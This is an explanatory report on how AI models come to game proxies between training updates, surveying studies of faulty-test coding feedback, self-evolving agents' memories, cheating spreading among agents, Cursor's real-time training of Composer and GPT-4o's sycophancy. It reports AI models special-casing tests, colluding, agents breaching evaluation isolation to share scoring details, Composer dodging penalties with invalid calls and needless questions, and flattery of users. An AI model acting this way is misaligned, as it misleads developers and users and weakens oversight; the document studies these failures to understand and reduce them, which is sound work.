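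How a system stores what it learns affects how easily developers can correct it. They can read an agent's written notes, delete a bad lesson, and see when it first appeared. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) instead writes a model's reasoning attempts into its weights before it gives a final answer. If a system kept such changes from one task to the next, developers could still restore an earlier copy of the weights, but they would first have to detect the bad lesson in the model's behaviour, and restoring the copy might also erase useful learning.

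## What AI models do between training updates

A model can start gaming a proxy between training updates, while its weights stay the same, because of a test result, note or message it has just read.

### Four ways to adapt with fixed weights

A coding model can often improve a program after running it and reading the error message, because the message is now part of the text it works from. Such feedback can also lead a model to raise its score without serving the goal, which researchers call *in-context reward hacking*. What the model learned disappears when the conversation ends.

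Gaming can also increase without the model learning anything, if a system makes repeated attempts and keeps the one with the best score. Suppose 2 per cent of a model's answers exploit a flaw in the scoring, and these always outscore honest answers. The system would return an exploit 2 per cent of the time if it generated one answer, and about 64 per cent of the time if it kept the best of 50. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) treats this kind of selection as a separate route to gaming, alongside changes to weights and to stored prompts.

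Stored memory lasts longer. An agent can save notes, step-by-step procedures and small programs it wrote as tools, and reuse them weeks later. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, survey research on agents that update themselves this way. They warn that a harmless record can become unsafe when an agent later gives it more authority or applies it where it does not fit.

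Agents that work in teams can also pick up tricks from each other's messages and shared files.

| How the model adapts | How long the change lasts | What the next training update can use |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback during a task | Until the conversation ends | The transcript, if the developer keeps it |
| Repeated attempts | Until the attempts end, though the chosen answer stays in use | All the attempts, if the system also logs the rejected ones |
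| Stored memory and tools | Until someone deletes or replaces them | Transcripts of tasks that used them, and the stored files if the developer collects them |
| Messages from other agents | As long as agents can still read or remember them | Each agent's transcript, though not necessarily who influenced whom |

Even when the transcript is available, an update reinforces any cheat that the training reward counts as a success. The update also leaves the model's old notes in place, so the updated model may read a bad lesson in them on its first day and start following it again.

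### Following a faulty test

In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what coding models do when the feedback is wrong. In each programming problem, they picked two tests with different expected answers and swapped the answers. If a correct program returned 3 for one input and 8 for another, the altered tests required 8 and 3. After each attempt, the model saw one test that its program had failed, either genuine or altered, and could revise the program but not the tests. The visible tests were a proxy for the goal of a working program, which the researchers measured with hidden tests that had the right answers.

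All six models in the experiment did worse on the 184 altered problems as the turns went on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse, although it kept improving when the tests were sound. GPT-5 would change its program to satisfy a faulty test and often change it back when a correct test appeared.

Most of the models seldom wrote code that just returned the required answer for a particular input. More often they treated their first reading of the problem as mistaken and solved a different problem. A human programmer might reasonably do the same after seeing a test fail, so "cheating" is too strong a word for much of this, though it still raised the proxy at the expense of the goal.

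Chen and colleagues then examined how training affects this behaviour. They trained two smaller models on coding problems with sound tests, and trained other copies on a mixture that included altered tests. These are the numbers of hacking behaviours they counted on the altered problems:

| Model | Before training | After training with sound tests | After training that included altered tests |
|---|---|---|---|
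| R1-Distill 8B | 61 | 196 | 119 |
| Qwen3 8B | 229 | 855 | 85 |

Ordinary training made the problem much worse. In Qwen3, cases of the blatant form, in which the program returns a demanded answer for a particular input, rose from 73 to 435. A better model also writes more correct programs that such special-casing can make wrong, but Qwen3's success rate on unaltered problems rose only from 47.4 to 56.9 per cent, too little to explain the increase. A likelier reason is that training nearly always rewarded following the visible tests. The counts depend on GPT-5's judgments, which matched the researchers' on 47 of 50 examples.

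The remedy took little extra work. The researchers reused the models' earlier attempts, replaced the feedback with results from altered tests, and trained the models to give a working program anyway. The trained Qwen3's success rate on altered problems fell from 47.0 to 41.4 per cent over the turns without these examples, but rose by 2.8 points to 50.5 per cent with them. The model did slightly worse on a separate set of problems, apparently because it had also come to rely less on correct feedback. The researchers knew in advance what kind of faulty feedback to prepare for, so the result is better evidence for anticipating problems than for updating models frequently.

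### Agents that learn from their own records

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, gave models records of past actions and the ratings they had earned, followed by a new request. In one example, a customer-service agent whose records link refunds to high ratings offers a refund nobody asked for. The rating is the proxy, and the interests of the company and its customers are the goal. Across 40 such cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, the models acted against those interests about 72 per cent of the time on average. Without the records, no model did so in any case.

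The researchers wrote these records by hand, so the figure measures how readily models follow a misleading history, not how often a real history would mislead them. They also ran a live simulation of a service agent for 100 rounds and tested the agent every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, then suddenly collapsed. Shortly before the collapse, according to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. That single success seems to have been enough to teach it that unreasonable refunds earn high ratings.

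Other changes may be too gradual for routine checks to detect. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that becomes 1 per cent less compliant with safety rules in each generation and has lost about 40 per cent of its original compliance after 50 generations. A developer who compares each version only with the previous one could miss this decline, which a comparison with the original release would reveal. That comparison would not have helped much with the refund agent, whose behaviour changed between one test and the next.

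Telling agents to treat their memories as references instead of rules reduced the share of harmful choices in the 40 cases from about 72 to 51 per cent, but did not bring the models back to how they behaved without memory.

Much of the harm in these studies did not come from gaming. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent distil lessons from three rounds of ordinary software repairs, and its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline in seven models that had stored experience only from harmless tasks. In one test of harmful web requests, GPT-4o's failure rate rose from 37 to 51 per cent. When the researchers replaced the stored experience with equally long instructions, the rate was 38 per cent, so the content of the experience caused the rise,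 not the extra length.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to the content of the memories, which show an agent how to finish tasks but not when to refuse them. No one rewarded these agents for accepting harmful requests, so accepting them did not raise any proxy. The study still shows that a model can change a good deal between updates and not recover by itself. None of the seven models returned to its original level of safety during the experiment, and safety declined further in longer runs of more than 800 steps. Adding memories of refusals helped, but it also made the agents refuse harmless requests.

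In another experiment, the reward explains behaviour that looks like gaming. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, let agents solve maths problems either by direct reasoning, which deducted 0.2 from the reward, or with a coding tool, which deducted 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. On a hard problem, the tool therefore yields a higher expected reward than direct reasoning if it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points.

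The agents built up a record of easy problems, where direct reasoning was usually enough, and then faced hard ones. One model that the researchers had trained to use the tool used it on 57.3 per cent of hard problems at the start and 17.2 per cent after five rounds, while its accuracy fell from 59.2 to 45.2 per cent. By these figures, its average reward on a hard problem fell from about 2.47 to 1.97. The agent lost more reward through wrong answers than it gained by avoiding the tool, so it did worse on the proxy as well as the goal. It had wrongly applied a lesson from easy problems to hard ones.

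Han and colleagues also had eight agents play a game that rewarded collusion only if enough of them took part. They had trained the agents not to collude. When four colluders were enough, 35.7 per cent colluded at first under the more effective of two training methods, compared with 76.8 per cent without training. Collusion then grew over the next rounds as agents saw it succeed. When six or eight were needed, early attempts failed and collusion declined, often to almost nothing. The agents adapted equally often in both versions, but the higher threshold left collusion unrewarded from the start.

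The effects of training can also last. In a separate bargaining game, trained agents mostly kept to their assigned side for all six rounds, while untrained agents strayed more as the game went on.

### How cheating spreads among agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports the largest experiments on how gaming passes from one agent to another, with about 20,000 agents, all with fixed weights. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program failed. Agents had instructions not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7 per cent cheated.

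In the team experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. To test whether seeing a cheat caused this, Vaid planted cheats in otherwise identical records. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent in the same model and from 9 to 86 per cent in the older GPT-4.1.

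Rejecting cheats did little to stop agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 34 per cent cheated anyway. In another, agents saw a note saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised its author. Even so, 68 per cent copied the cheat, compared with 96 per cent without the note.

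Other agents can still learn from rejected code how to pass the faulty test, which honest code never passes. In the toy model of tricks and reviews, a trick stops being used once a review catches it. Here the reviewer caught nearly every trick but left it where the next agent could read it. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops them from spreading.

An honest agent could post a warning that named the faulty test and the rule. After the warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record did not yet label the cheat, compared with 82 per cent if the record already marked it as accepted. This supports the view that correction can come too late, even when the delay is only the time between an automatic check and a teammate's message.

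The cheating spread quickly but often did not last. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70 per cent of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Vaid placed one persistent cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over the next three rounds, but on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Starting afresh removed most of the learned cheating, though the notes tested were not a permanent library that agents add to for months.

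Something similar has happened outside experiments designed to produce it. The evaluation group METR (2026) found that about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation had communicated with one another, although they were supposed to be isolated, and had shared information about how the evaluation was scored.

### Learned during the task or already trained in

An agent that cheats after reading a teammate's code may have learned to cheat from it, or the code may have triggered a habit that training had already put into the weights. Deleting the code would remove cheating learned from it, but not a habit in the weights.

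Researchers can test whether an experience during a task matters by giving the same model the same task with and without that experience. Vaid, Shao and colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues all did this and found large differences. But this comparison can't show that the model learned *how* to game from the experience.

Vaid's results suggest that the models often already knew how to cheat. In one condition, agents worked alone and had no cheat to copy, but their instructions included a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases with that sentence and in 4 of 68 without it. The sentence contained no method, so the agents must have been able to work one out, and they seem to have treated the sentence as permission.

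Differences between models also suggest that training affects whether they copy cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same accepted cheats and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This result does not establish a general ranking, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

To measure what training contributes, researchers have to change the training and keep the task the same. *COBALT* does this. Its counts for Qwen3 rose from 229 to 855 with one kind of training and fell to 85 with another, which shows that training can greatly increase or reduce a model's readiness to follow bad feedback. Han and colleagues' experiments on collusion also compare trained and untrained models.

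*Countdown-Code* (2026) trained two models with a prompt that pointed out a loophole in the scoring, and the models exploited it nearly 100 per cent of the time. Without the prompt, the exploitation almost vanished. The models' weights were the same in both cases, so a developer who tested them only without the prompt would have seen almost no gaming and could easily have missed the habit they had learned in training.

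Real incidents rarely allow such clean comparisons. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that the agents in the case METR investigated probably would not have found the shared channel unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests that training agents to work with helper agents may have taught them to copy their peers in general. If so, even gaming that an agent learns from a message depends partly on its training.

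### What a five-hour training loop changes

Developers could try to keep up by training more often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes such a system for Cursor's coding model, Composer. Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI features, says it can release a new version of the model as often as every five hours. The company is describing its own product, and it gives no sample sizes or margins of error for its results.

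Cursor starts each cycle with billions of tokens from users' work with the current version of Composer. It turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become much worse. In a comparison that gave different users different versions, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 per cent.

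These gains are modest, and the measures are proxies. For example, a user may keep an edit that contains a hidden bug. But an edit that stays in someone's project is probably better evidence of useful work than a score in a simulated task.

Cursor also found two forms of gaming. One involved the tool calls Composer has to make to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid penalties by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

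Composer also learned to ask unnecessary questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor noticed in monitoring that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward to stabilise the rate. Cursor does not describe the new reward in detail.

Both tricks let the model avoid a bad score. Suppose a good edit scores 1, a bad edit scores −1, and a question scores 0. An edit with a 40 per cent chance of success has an expected score of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the model does better by asking a question, even if the user's request was clear.

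Cursor had deliberately used a similar incentive in an earlier product that suggests code as people type. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain illustrate this in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for none. A suggestion then has a positive expected reward only if its chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Cursor wanted this model to stay silent when unsure. Asking a question affected Composer's reward in much the same way as staying silent, but often did not help the user.

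Cursor argues that gaming is a greater risk in this kind of training but also harder for a model to get away with. The model can exploit every step between the user's response and the final reward. But users who need working code will notice if they don't get it, whereas a cheat in a simulated task just produces a higher score. Cursor says each attempted cheat therefore becomes a kind of bug report.

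That is plausible for failures that users can see and that affect the reward or another measure the company watches, but less convincing for faults that users miss. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that models and the systems that evaluate them often adapt to each other until they share the same blind spots. In Cursor's own examples, the five-hour loop also did not correct the gaming by itself. The model learned both tricks through the loop, and people had to notice them and change the reward. The company does not say how long either trick lasted, so we don't know how quickly it catches tricks compared with how quickly the model finds them.

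Even five hours between updates is long compared with many conversations. If an agent copies a teammate's cheat within minutes, the task may be over before the next version arrives. More frequent updates can make later agents less inclined to cheat, but they can't correct an agent halfway through a task.

Cursor expects feedback to become rarer as agents take on longer tasks and return to the user only every few hours or less often. When it wrote its account, users typically responded within an hour of an edit. The feedback should also be clearer, because users will judge a complete result. This could reduce the bias towards quick results that a short review interval creates.

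Longer tasks would also make a five-hour update loop harder to maintain. Cursor wants to train each version mostly on data from that version, because older data makes training harder and increases the risk of pushing a behaviour too far. An eight-hour task that starts with a new version can't finish before the next update is due. Cursor would have to wait longer between updates, use older data, or reward unfinished work.

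### A fast signal that taught flattery

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, shows what can happen when quick feedback gets too much weight. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, a tendency to please that researchers call *sycophancy*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

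This gaming was learned in training, since the update changed the weights before users met the new version. The checks before release did not stop it. OpenAI's standard tests generally showed good results, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive user data. Testing more users in the same way would probably have made the company more confident in the wrong decision.

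OpenAI corrected the problem quickly once it became clear. The company began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had revealed the problem, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Most users therefore had the faulty model for only a few days, but ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

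OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, far fewer than Cursor's loop would allow. OpenAI limited the damage because it watched for problems after release, had an earlier version to return to, and was willing to disregard its favourable test results.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let testers' concerns block a launch even when the figures look good. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction improves the proxy but slows feedback, because long-term satisfaction takes longer to measure.
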